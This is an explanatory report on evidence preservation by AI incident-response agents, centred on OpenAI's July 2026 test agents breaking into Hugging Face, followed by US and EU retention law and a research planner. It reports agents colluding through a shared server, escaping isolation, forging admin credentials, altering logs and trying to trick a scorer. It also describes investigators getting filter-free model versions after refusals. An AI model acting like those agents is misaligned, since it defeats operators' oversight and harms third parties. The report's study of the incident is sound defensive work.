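The agent should not send the question through a system that the intruder may control. Portland State's notes recommend a separate channel, because an intruder who can read the company's email or chat may learn about the response. An intruder who can also send messages could approve the wipe.

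Often nobody will answer when the agent asks whether to wipe a machine. Sophos found that 88% of ransomware deployments and 79% of data theft took place outside business hours. The agent should try the next person on the list, but it should not treat the lack of a reply as permission to destroy evidence. If isolation has stopped the harm, the agent should keep the machine isolated, finish collecting evidence and restore the service on a new machine if it can. Keeping the old machine then costs little more than its storage, and the decision to wipe it can wait until morning.

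If there is no spare machine and the service has to come back, the agent should save what the rule justifies, check that the copies open and then rebuild, provided the organisation has authorised this in advance. If the harm is still going on, the agent should use the least destructive authorised step that will stop it, such as pausing a virtual machine, or killing a process if a pause is impossible. In either case, it should record whom it tried to reach, what it destroyed and why it could not wait.

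Organisations can settle much of this before an incident. According to Portland State's notes, a good playbook (a written procedure for one type of incident) should specify what evidence responders must save before they act and who decides to take a system offline. An agent's playbook should also set a rough limit on how much harm delay may cause and list the destructive steps the agent may take if nobody answers.

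## The OpenAI and Hugging Face responses of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Responders at both companies saved evidence that later proved valuable. But OpenAI restarted its tests two days after finding one of its own servers compromised, and a day later the agents were messaging each other through the rebuilt server.

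The tests used ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, some of which were probably impossible. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some got stuck and began leaving each other messages in Artifactory, a repository from which they could install software. They then found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory and got into Hugging Face's production systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the main message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

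People at the two companies led most of the response. Software raised alerts and AI agents helped analyse logs, but the incident did not test a responder agent. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders trace an alert to the tests, and on-call staff advise that the tests can continue |
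| 5 July | Responders find Artifactory compromised, take it offline and preserve its storage |
| 6 July | A rebuilt Artifactory goes online |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
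| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI's responders to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Responders save and remove files from an outside account, then contact Hugging Face and find the connection |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly takes responsibility |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the main model involved and its close relatives |

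### Evidence saved, tests restarted

OpenAI could have stopped the tests on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised against stopping. The tests ran for another week, until the agents overloaded Artifactory and it went down late on 4 July.

On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that somebody had taken administrator control. They took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt server online less than six hours after opening a security incident. This is close to what a responder agent should do with a compromised server, and preserving the storage evidently didn't prevent a quick recovery.

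Earlier accounts suggested that OpenAI had destroyed the messages. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company "cleared the message board". Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which summarised a talk by OpenAI staff, said that the company deleted the messages. OpenAI may well have removed them from the working service and kept them in the old storage, in which case all three accounts are correct.

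flyingpenguin's *Black Hat OpenAI Presentation Digs a Deeper Hole*, written before OpenAI disclosed that it had kept the storage, called the response "wipe and rebuild". Its other criticism has held up better, which is that OpenAI cleaned up without removing the root cause. Responders had blocked the route by which agents gained administrator control, but agents could still write to Artifactory. Part of the cause was also in the model. According to OpenAI, the agents that set up the new board ran a model that it had trained while the old board and its internet access were available. Rebuilding a server can't remove a habit that a model learned in training.

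OpenAI says the existence of the board and the significance of the messages were "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Yet its responders had identified the board on 27 June, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI discovered the messages in early July. These accounts could all be true if the people who saw the board didn't tell the leaders about it, or didn't explain why it mattered. OpenAI doesn't say in its report when anyone examined the preserved storage, so it is unclear whether the leaders lacked the evidence or misjudged it.

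In either case, saving the storage did not prevent the restart. Telling the right person on 6 July that "agents in separate tests are using this server to help each other get around our controls" might have done more good than a perfect disk image. A responder agent that saves evidence should also report what it has found, and what nobody has examined yet, to whoever decides when to restore the service. Delaying the restart would probably have done little harm, because these were internal tests and no customer depended on them.

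### Key material in a readable cache

On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material in Artifactory's cache that could be used to forge administrator credentials. Earlier activity had left it in a part of the cache that anyone with access to the server could read without logging in. The agents used the material to regain administrator control.

Agents had stolen the underlying key on 13 July, a week after the rebuild, so the responders had not overlooked it on 5 July. OpenAI had not yet detected the theft. Still, the episode is a good reason not to assume that evidence is safe just because nobody has deleted it. An intruder's leftover files can be as useful to the next intruder as they are to investigators. An agent that finds such files should quarantine them and have the key replaced. Quarantine alone would not have been enough here, because agents had also sent the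 key to an outside site.

### The files that connected two investigations

The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the meantime, agents took control of more of the company's research infrastructure. The responders first had to work out what the alert meant, and at that point they had no reason to connect it with Hugging Face. OpenAI does not attribute the delay to collecting evidence.

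OpenAI's timeline records at 17:11 that containers and storage volumes created by agents were deleted and "cleanup performed", but doesn't identify who did it. The entries just before it describe actions by agents, and responders did not begin stopping the tests until 26 minutes later, so the agents may have cleaned up after themselves, though OpenAI's staff could also have done it. The difference matters to an investigator because cleanup by staff is a normal part of the response, while cleanup by the agents may be a suspect destroying evidence. OpenAI's internal records may settle the question, but the published timeline leaves out who acted, which a custody record should always include.

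Over the next few hours, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Disabling the repositories stopped the agents' exchange without erasing the messages. Outside investigators later used a copy of the main message board from 20 July.

The agents had also stored files in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The files were publicly accessible and included stolen credentials, so leaving them there would have been risky. Responders preserved the files and then removed them. They found Hugging Face credentials in the preserved files and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials.

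Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its responders knew an intruder had taken them. It had also found OpenAI's Artifactory address and the same outside account in its investigation. The two companies had been in touch three days earlier, when OpenAI was asking only as a worried customer. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI took a week to learn that its agents were responsible.

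If responders had deleted the files without copying them, the companies would probably still have found the connection, because Hugging Face already had the address of OpenAI's server. But it could have taken longer, and meanwhile neither company would have known that the other had half of the evidence. Copying the files first was a very good choice because it did not require leaving them public.

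OpenAI then quarantined the model. By 23 July it had shut down the known workloads that used this family of models and locked down the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July. Because OpenAI kept the weights instead of deleting them, the model could still be tested later. But Wijk and colleagues could not run it during their investigation, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Wijk's team could read what the agents had written, but couldn't test whether the main model would have behaved differently with other instructions. This restriction was reasonable, since the model had just broken into another company. But somebody has to provide a safe way to run a locked model if it is to remain useful as evidence.

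### How Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the extract from its technical timeline in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The agents may have taken other actions that the company could not recover.

The most detailed records came from a server that neither company owned. The agents had taken over a sandbox rented by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for the attack. While Hugging Face was working to stop the intrusion, it retrieved some of the agents' logs from this sandbox. It then reconstructed a list of commands from them and matched it with its own logs from its API and the machines that process datasets. This matching matters because the intruder could have altered the sandbox logs, but making them agree with Hugging Face's own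 records would have been much harder.

As in the OALABS case, investigators depended heavily on files that an intruder had left on somebody else's machine. If the sandbox's owner had noticed the problem first and rebuilt the sandbox, Hugging Face would have had to rely mostly on its own logs. It could not read many of these at first because the agents had compressed and encrypted much of what they sent. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a simple search of the logs found only 25% of the stolen secrets, and investigators found the rest after they worked out the encoding. An agent that deleted the log lines it could not interpret to save space would have lost most of the list of credentials to replace.

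The volume of activity was the other difficulty. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying that thousands of failed attempts hid the successful ones. About 44% of the recovered actions took place on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face's security tools had produced warnings, but nothing combined them into a serious enough alert. Rebuilding the timeline by hand was impractical, so the company used AI agents, which it says did in hours what would usually take days.

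The two companies' timelines do not fully match. Hugging Face's timeline, according to noze, shows agents running commands with full control of the Modal customer's sandbox at 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI puts the first confirmed control of this kind at 11:34. The companies may be describing different commands, or OpenAI may have had poorer records of a machine it didn't run. Someone with only one timeline would not know there was a discrepancy to investigate.

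Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, draws a different lesson in an article for SANS, a security training organisation. He reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images because scattered pieces of test code looked just like rootkits, malware that hides deep in a system. Lee argues that when an attacker produces so much misleading material, rebuilding systems is better than reconstructing the attacker's path, which may be partly invented.

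This is convincing as advice on restoring a service, because responders who can't tell harmless code from a rootkit should not put the machine back into use. But a rebuild doesn't replace an investigation, and Hugging Face also did the reconstruction. An agent in the same position should save the suspect machines' disks and logs before rebuilding, so that investigators can separate the real malware from the test code later.

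### When the hosted models refused

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading models through commercial APIs. This required sending them large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safeguards, which could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one, blocked the requests. noze identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable, both made by Anthropic.

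The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. The company recommends that other organisations choose and test such a model before they have an incident.

The refusals came from more than one provider's models. Wijk and colleagues had the same problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol while working at OpenAI's offices to study the incident, until the company gave them a version without the cybersecurity filters. They had OpenAI's agreement and could ask for an exception, while Hugging Face was still dealing with the aftermath of an intrusion.

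Hugging Face stresses that it is not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. That caution is right, because an attacker can also claim to be investigating an incident and could easily fool a provider that didn't check. Providers could approve known security teams in advance. Lee thinks an exception process is no substitute for a tested local model, which is probably true for a company with its own AI hardware. But many smaller organisations couldn't run a model as large as GLM-5.2, so advance approval could help them a lot.

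For a responder agent, a refusal could come at a much worse time than it did for Hugging Face. An agent built on a hosted model might isolate a server and start to read the malware, only for its provider to block every further request. If saving the evidence depends on the same model, the evidence may disappear while the agent is blocked. A prewritten collection script avoids this because it can copy the evidence without a model having to read it.

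### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of the main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. It also set the scope, which ended on 13 July, and almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. They therefore did not assess how OpenAI handled the evidence on 5 July or 20 July.

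OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search tends to miss whatever the searcher did not think to look for. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI provided nearly 1,200 transcripts from agents that had used the board, partly overlapping with the first set. The investigators substantially revised their report as a result.

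To check what was still missing, they also took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts recorded only a little over 90% of it. Resets of the agents' containers explained part of the gap. Anyone with two independent records of the same events can do a similar check, so a responder agent has a strong reason to save both, even when they seem redundant.

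In a shorter summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reported that agents altered some logs they could reach, but investigators saw no successful edit to the source of the transcripts. That finding covers only the period up to 13 July. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, the day after agents had gained control of the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed the board in any important way, but they can't rule it out.

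The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, where it ran only about 5% of the agents. Its analysis was often unreliable. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent's description of a malicious code change was deceptive. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies from the model, but were not confident that they would have caught them.

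Having a suspect's own model review the evidence is a weakness, and a second model from another developer would have been a useful check. But the investigators say the work would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. They estimate they used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided for free.

The agents' written reasoning provided evidence of their motives that was missing from Hugging Face's logs. Hugging Face saw that the agents had accessed five datasets that seemed to contain test solutions, and inferred that they wanted to steal the answers. That was a reasonable inference from the logs, but only OpenAI had the records that could correct it. According to Wijk and colleagues, many of the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers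 as legitimate. Visible reasoning is imperfect evidence of motive, but here it came from many agents and was consistent with their messages to each other.

### From one incident to a responder agent

This incident is well documented partly because it was so serious. Companies rarely publish long reports about an engineer wiping a server without consequences, so this case cannot show how often saved evidence turns out to matter. The two AI companies involved also had unusual resources. A small firm would probably not have a spare cluster to run a large model, or six-figure computing credits.

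The incident provides little direct evidence about how well an AI agent would have handled the cleanup. An agent might have read the messages on 5 July within minutes and recommended against restarting, or it might have deleted the old storage to restore service sooner.

OpenAI is starting to automate some of these decisions. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, and it is building tools to end tests automatically when nobody responds. These changes are sensible, given that the tests continued for a week after the June alert. OpenAI's published plan covers who may pause tests, isolate systems and approve a restart, but it doesn't specify what to save first. The shutdown tool should at least save the memory of the agents' containers before shutting them down.

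## When records must be kept and when they must be deleted

Companies routinely delete records, usually legally. Old logs cost money to store, and logs that contain personal data can harm people if stolen. But once a company has good reason to expect a lawsuit or an official investigation, it is much less free to delete records that could be relevant. For example, if a customer's lawyer sends the company a letter threatening to sue, a deletion command that an agent ran harmlessly the day before could now destroy evidence.

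### Where routine deletion ends

US courts call the destruction of such evidence spoliation. According to the District of Arizona's *Fast v. GoDaddy.com LLC* (2022), the term also covers materially altering evidence or failing to preserve it, once a duty to preserve has begun. That duty usually begins when a company can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit, sometimes months before anyone files one. A break-in that exposes thousands of customers' records would normally trigger the duty, but one infected laptop usually wouldn't. Once the duty begins, the company must suspend normal deletion of anything relevant, which is called a legal hold.

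Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party to a lawsuit loses electronic records it should have preserved because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep them, and the records can't be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures that go no further than repairing that harm. It can impose severe penalties only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the records. These penalties include telling the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable to that party, or deciding the case against it.

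Allman (2024) explains in *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific "Intent to Deprive" Requirement* that the current rule took effect in December 2015 to give federal courts a single standard. Intent is hard to prove. Even gross negligence is not enough for the severe penalties, according to the District of Maryland in *Fowler v. Tenth Planet, Inc.*

Courts can still penalize a party that loses evidence through carelessness. Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts* describes a case in which a defendant failed to preserve text messages. The court let both sides argue to the jury about what the missing messages might have shown, and made the defendant pay legal fees. IADC's *To Have and to Hold* (2023), a paper on legal holds, reports that courts have also excused accidental losses when the party took reasonable steps to preserve the evidence.

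The rule covers only records that nobody can replace, so a good copy protects the company as well as the investigation. An agent that takes a snapshot before wiping a server may save its owner from a penalty.

Destroying records can also be a crime. Under *18 U.S.C. § 1519*, anyone who knowingly destroys, alters or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison. The investigation need not have started. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *19.4 Obstruction of Justice*, covers an "actual or contemplated" investigation.

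Congress passed this law in 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded documents about its client Enron. Prosecutors had to use an older law against the firm, and the Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005. The Court noted that managers can ordinarily tell staff to follow a valid retention policy. The case was difficult because Andersen's managers had reminded staff of the policy as an official inquiry approached. An agent that checks only whether a retention policy exists would miss the problem with the timing.

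### Who answers when an agent deletes the records

The company is responsible to the court under Rule 37(e) when its agent deletes records, just as it would be if a badly configured email server deleted them. If the company let the agent delete logs without giving it a way to check which ones were on legal hold, the company would struggle to show that it took reasonable steps to preserve them. The AI's developer is not normally a party to the lawsuit, though the company might sue the developer afterwards.

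Intent is harder to judge. If an employee tells an agent to destroy records so that the other side can't use them, the employee has the intent, and the use of software changes little. But suppose an agent deletes logs after its own mistake and writes in its reasoning that nobody will notice. The company could argue that it was careless at most, because no person wanted the logs gone. Its opponent could reply that a company should not escape the penalty by delegating the deletion. If the company had seen the agent do this before and left it running, a court might infer intent from the company's own conduct, without ruling on the agent's motives.

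Criminal law applies to people and companies, not to software. Federal law punishes a person who wilfully causes someone else to carry out a criminal act, and a court would probably treat a person who used an agent to destroy records the same way. Section 1519 is much harder to apply to a deletion that no person ordered or knew about. An employee who later discovers the deletion and erases the agent's trace to hide it from investigators could commit the crime.

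No US court appears to have decided:

- whether an agent's apparent motive can count as the company's intent
- what safeguards a company needs before it gives an agent the power to delete records
- how much of an agent trace, including the visible reasoning, a company under a legal hold has to keep

The law also leaves out many people who need the evidence. The server owner in the OALABS case probably had no legal duty to preserve anything for the 14 companies that the intruder attacked, so an agent that saved only what the law required would have wiped that server.

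### The EU AI Act's rules on logs and altered systems

The EU AI Act requires logs to be kept and limits changes to a system after a serious incident, but only for "high-risk" AI systems. These are mainly systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and policing, and safety components of the products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

EU legislators postponed many of these rules in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The current position is:

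| Provision | Who must comply | What they must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Providers | Build in automatic logging of events | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
| Article 19 | Providers | Keep the logs they control for at least six months | The same dates |
| Article 26(6) | Deployers, meaning organisations that use the system | Keep the logs they control for at least six months | The same dates |
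| Article 73(6) | Providers | Inform the authorities before certain changes to the system | Formally 2 August 2026, but probably without much effect until the dates above |

The uncertainty about Article 73 arises because the amendment did not postpone it. It applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

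The logging duties are modest. The European Commission's *Article 12* covers events over the system's lifetime, but the minimum retention period is six months, and logs kept only that long would not show how an intruder got in a year ago. The Commission's *Article 26* lets data protection law override this minimum for deployers, and the text of Article 19 published by Holistic AI has the same exception for providers.

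The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report a serious incident, such as a death, and then investigate it without delay. During the investigation, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the AI system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For example, if a medical AI system recommends a dangerous treatment, the provider can't replace the model with a retrained version to see whether the fault disappears until it has told the authorities.

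The provider must inform the authorities but does not need their permission. It can report quickly because the Act allows the first report to be incomplete. That report is normally due within 15 days, or within ten if someone has died and two if critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted.

Read literally, the limit covers only alterations made as part of an investigation, so it may not cover an urgent repair. The law firm Latham & Watkins gives a broader description of the Commission's draft guidance, saying it prohibits such alterations "during the investigation" without informing the authorities. Before making either kind of change, a cautious provider would inform the authorities and save the old weights, instructions and settings, so that investigators could still test the version that caused the harm.

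Most responder agents will probably fall outside these rules, because under the Act's recitals, components used solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components of critical infrastructure. Article 73 also protects the AI system rather than the machines it damaged. But an ordinary agent can still cause someone else to break the rules. For example, an agent that frees up disk space on a server running a hiring system could delete logs that the employer has to keep.

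The 2026 amendment also gave the EU's AI Office a power that resembles a legal hold. The office can order a company to keep all the data and documents the office considers necessary to check compliance. This power covers only systems the office supervises directly, such as those a company has built on its own general-purpose model.

### Rules for accident sites

Aviation and mining have much stricter rules than software. In the United States, operators must leave the site of a serious aircraft accident (49 CFR 830.10) or a mine accident (30 CFR 50.12) undisturbed, with a few exceptions.

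| | Aircraft | Mines |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator must not disturb | Wreckage, cargo and mail | The accident site and any related area |
| Exceptions for people | Removing injured or trapped people, protecting the public from injury | Rescuing or recovering someone, preventing or ending an imminent danger |
| Exceptions for property | Protecting the wreckage from further damage | Preventing the destruction of mining equipment |
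| When the restriction ends | When federal investigators take custody of the wreckage or release it | When all investigations end, or a federal mine safety manager gives permission |

Neither rule has an exception for resuming operations. A mine operator who wants to restart production at the accident site has to wait or ask for permission. Applying this requirement to every hacked server would be excessive, because there are far too many incidents and no agency is prepared to take custody of the machines. Unlike a mine operator, who can't move the tunnel, a company can also often restore its service on another machine.

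Much of the rest applies well to agents. The exceptions allow only what is necessary, so rescuing a trapped miner doesn't justify clearing the whole tunnel. Similarly, an agent that has to kill a ransomware process to save files has no reason to also wipe the disk. An aircraft operator that has to move wreckage must first, if possible, make sketches, notes and photographs of where everything was. For an agent, the equivalent is to save a process list or a snapshot before it changes anything. Somebody other than the operator decides when the restriction ends, which would be a sensible rule for an agent that may have caused the incident.

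The comparison with aircraft wreckage is weakest when leaving things alone is dangerous, because a compromised server can attack other servers. Preserving evidence is also much easier with software than with a crashed plane, since an agent can often copy a disk exactly and then repair the original.

### Duties to delete

An agent that kept everything would break other laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose, and to keep it in a form that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires. Investigating a break-in is a legitimate purpose, but it would rarely justify keeping a copy of every employee's mailbox for ten years. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported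 that these were still under negotiation.

People can also ask an organisation to erase their data. The organisation can refuse if it needs the data for legal claims, or if EU or national law requires it to keep the data. A US court order doesn't automatically count as such a law, so a company that operates in both the EU and the US can face conflicting duties.

A company can usually keep a memory image that contains secrets such as passwords, because it can change them. But some material is illegal even to possess, most obviously child sexual abuse material. An agent that finds such material should not copy it into evidence storage, because the copy could itself be illegal and more people could see it. The agent should stop reading, block access to the original and to any snapshot it has already taken that contains the material, and alert a person the organisation has named in advance, who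 can contact the police. It should not delete anything unless that person, after taking legal advice, tells it to.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

A copyright case shows how the duty to keep records can conflict with the duty to delete them. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 over the use of its articles to train AI, and other publishers later joined the case. They wanted logs of ChatGPT's output to see whether it reproduced their work. OpenAI was deleting some of these logs, partly because users had asked it to.

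In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused the publishers' request to make OpenAI preserve all its output logs. She asked whether OpenAI could instead separate or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI still had not said whether it would do this without an order. On 13 May, Wang ordered the company to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

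OpenAI asked the court to reconsider the preservation order and lost. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that in June, Judge Sidney Stein accepted the inference that some users might delete conversations because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. If so, the remaining conversations would make infringement look rarer than it was. This worry is reasonable, but preserving a random sample of the deleted conversations could have tested it while intruding much less on the privacy of users, most of whom had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

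In October, the two sides agreed to end the broad order. OpenAI could resume normal deletion for conversations from 26 September onward, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). It had to retain what it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving the outputs of certain accounts.

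The dispute then moved from keeping the logs to handing them over. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised logs because the company had not explained how this would endanger users when a protective order already restricted the logs' use, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). OpenAI (2025) objected that disclosure of this many logs was disproportionate to the needs of the case. In March 2026, Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million more and put off deciding whether to penalise it, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

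The publishers asked for penalties again on 9 July. They accused OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search its data, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. O'Brien and Noveck (2026) report in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* that a lawyer for the *Daily News* accused OpenAI of "hiding and destroying evidence". These are one side's allegations. In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright claims, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

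An agent managing deletions at OpenAI would have had to change its practice on 13 May and again in the autumn, and to treat European users differently from American ones. It could not have learned these requirements from the conversations themselves, so it would have needed an up-to-date list of legal holds and a rule to check that list before every deletion.

Wang's instruction to segregate the data is also a good model for an agent. The agent can remove a record from ordinary use and lock it in separate storage that only a few people can open. It should note which hold each record belongs to, so that it can delete the record when the hold ends. Otherwise the company could easily end up permanently storing data that people had asked it to erase.

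### Three instructions to delete

Suppose an agent manages a company's records and an employee tells it to delete all server logs more than 30 days old. This is normal maintenance, so the agent should usually do it without asking, after checking for legal holds, minimum retention periods and open incidents. If responders found an intruder on two servers last week, the agent should keep the logs relevant to the break-in, delete the rest and report what it kept.

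The agent should be more careful if somebody has just shortened the retention schedule. A company that moves from one year to 30 days to save storage is doing nothing unusual. If it does so the day after receiving a lawyer's letter, the agent should ask the legal team before deleting any records that the old schedule would have kept.

Suppose a customer asks the company to delete their personal data, and an employee passes the request to the agent. The agent should first check that the request came from the customer, because an intruder who has taken over the account might also want its records deleted. It should then block ordinary use of any records the company still needs, such as invoices for tax purposes or messages for a lawsuit, and delete the rest. For example, it should delete the customer's browsing history even if it keeps an invoice because of a dispute.

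The company should tell the customer what it has kept and why, normally within a month. The agent should avoid copying the customer's data into its own trace while deleting it. A record that it deleted customer 4817's profile at 10:32 is enough to show what happened and much less intrusive than a copy of the profile.

The third instruction comes from a manager, who writes, "Delete the messages about the fake invoices before the auditors arrive." The agent should refuse, because the manager wants the messages gone before an audit, they may show who committed a fraud, and destroying them could be a crime if a federal investigation is likely. The manager's authority over ordinary files doesn't change this, because the company may need the messages to find out who has been stealing from it.

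The agent should tell the manager that it has not deleted the messages and suggest asking the company's lawyers. Pretending to delete them while keeping a copy would be dishonest and would make the agent's other reports harder to trust. The agent should leave the messages where they are and keep its normal record of the request. If the company has given it a way to contact the legal or compliance team, it should do so, especially if the messages will soon be deleted automatically.

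The "fake invoices" could be test data that staff created to try out new accounting software, and the manager might only want to avoid confusing the auditors. If so, the lawyers can confirm it in a few minutes and approve the deletion. The agent needs only enough suspicion to justify leaving the messages alone for now, so it doesn't have to decide whether a fraud took place.

### Why keeping a record differs from reporting it

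Refusing to delete the messages does not mean the agent should send them to the police or a newspaper. If it keeps them, people who know more can decide what to do, and can still delete them later. Nobody can take back a report to outsiders, which could expose trade secrets and private conversations and damage the reputation of someone who did nothing wrong.

The agent also needs much stronger evidence to accuse someone than to keep a file. It may have seen only one side of a conversation, or somebody may have planted the messages to provoke a report. If agents at many companies flagged 100,000 suspicious conversations a year and were wrong about 5% of them, reporting every one would produce 5,000 false accusations. Keeping the records without reporting them would limit the harm from those mistakes to some wasted storage and some privacy risk.

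The best argument for reporting fraud to outsiders is that the people in charge may be committing it. They could ignore the agent's refusal and delete the messages themselves. This limits what a refusal can achieve, but it still helps, because someone then has to destroy the evidence personally after a clear warning, and may leave traces. An agent that contacted outsiders whenever it distrusted its managers would need far better judgement about people it can't question and events it can't investigate.

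The law requires organisations to report some incidents to outsiders. Under the GDPR, a company normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator about a personal data breach that puts people at risk, and Article 73 of the AI Act will require providers to report serious incidents. These duties fall on the organisation, so an agent should alert the responsible person quickly, save the evidence and help draft the report. It should send the report itself only if the organisation has authorised it.

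## How current agents treat evidence

Researchers who build AI agents for incident response generally want the agents to preserve evidence, but few check whether it survives. Their systems include preservation as a stage of the response, while their tests mainly reward fast and complete recovery. General-purpose agents, such as coding assistants, usually have no preservation stage.

### A model with six flags

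Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025), in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, trained a small language model to recommend response steps to security staff. The model reads the logs and alerts from an incident and tracks the response with six flags, each of which is 0 or 1:

- containment: the attack can no longer spread
- assessment: responders know how far the attack reached and how serious it is
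- preservation: the forensic evidence is safe
- eviction: the attacker has lost access and the malicious code is gone
- hardening: the same attack would not work again
- restoration: services are running and users can reach them

All six start at 0. The recovery time *T* is the number of actions it takes to turn them all to 1:

*T* = min { *t* > 0 : *s*(t) = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) }

Here *s*(t) is the list of flags after *t* actions. At each step, the model proposes three possible actions. For each one, it simulates three ways the response could continue, predicting the flags after every action until all six are 1. The planner then picks the action with the shortest average simulation. If the simulations that follow disconnecting a server take five, six and seven further actions, disconnecting it scores 1 + 6 = 7.

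The response isn't complete until the preservation flag is 1, so the planner can't skip preserving evidence. But no rule puts preservation before eviction. With perfect predictions, the planner would still preserve evidence first, because wiping the only copy would keep the flag from ever reaching 1 and make the recovery time infinite.

The predictions are not perfect, and the model that proposes the actions also evaluates the flags. It uses the incident's description and the text of the proposed action, and doesn't open any saved file to check whether the copy worked. It learned to do this from 68,000 examples. Hammar and colleagues built 500 of them from attacks on their own test network and chose the correct answers by hand. Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3 generated the rest.

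The planner's safeguard against bad advice also does little to protect evidence. Hammar and colleagues count an action as hallucinated if it leaves the expected remaining recovery time unchanged. Wiping an uncopied disk sets the eviction flag to 1, so it can easily look like progress.

One of the paper's reference answers shows how much the flag leaves open. Ransomware has infected a Windows server, and the recommended plan is to disconnect the server, check the network for other infected machines, copy the disk bit by bit, wipe it, upgrade the operating system and restore the data from a backup. The plan rightly copies the disk before wiping it, but the condensed version in the paper doesn't mention memory, which might have held the key to the encrypted files.

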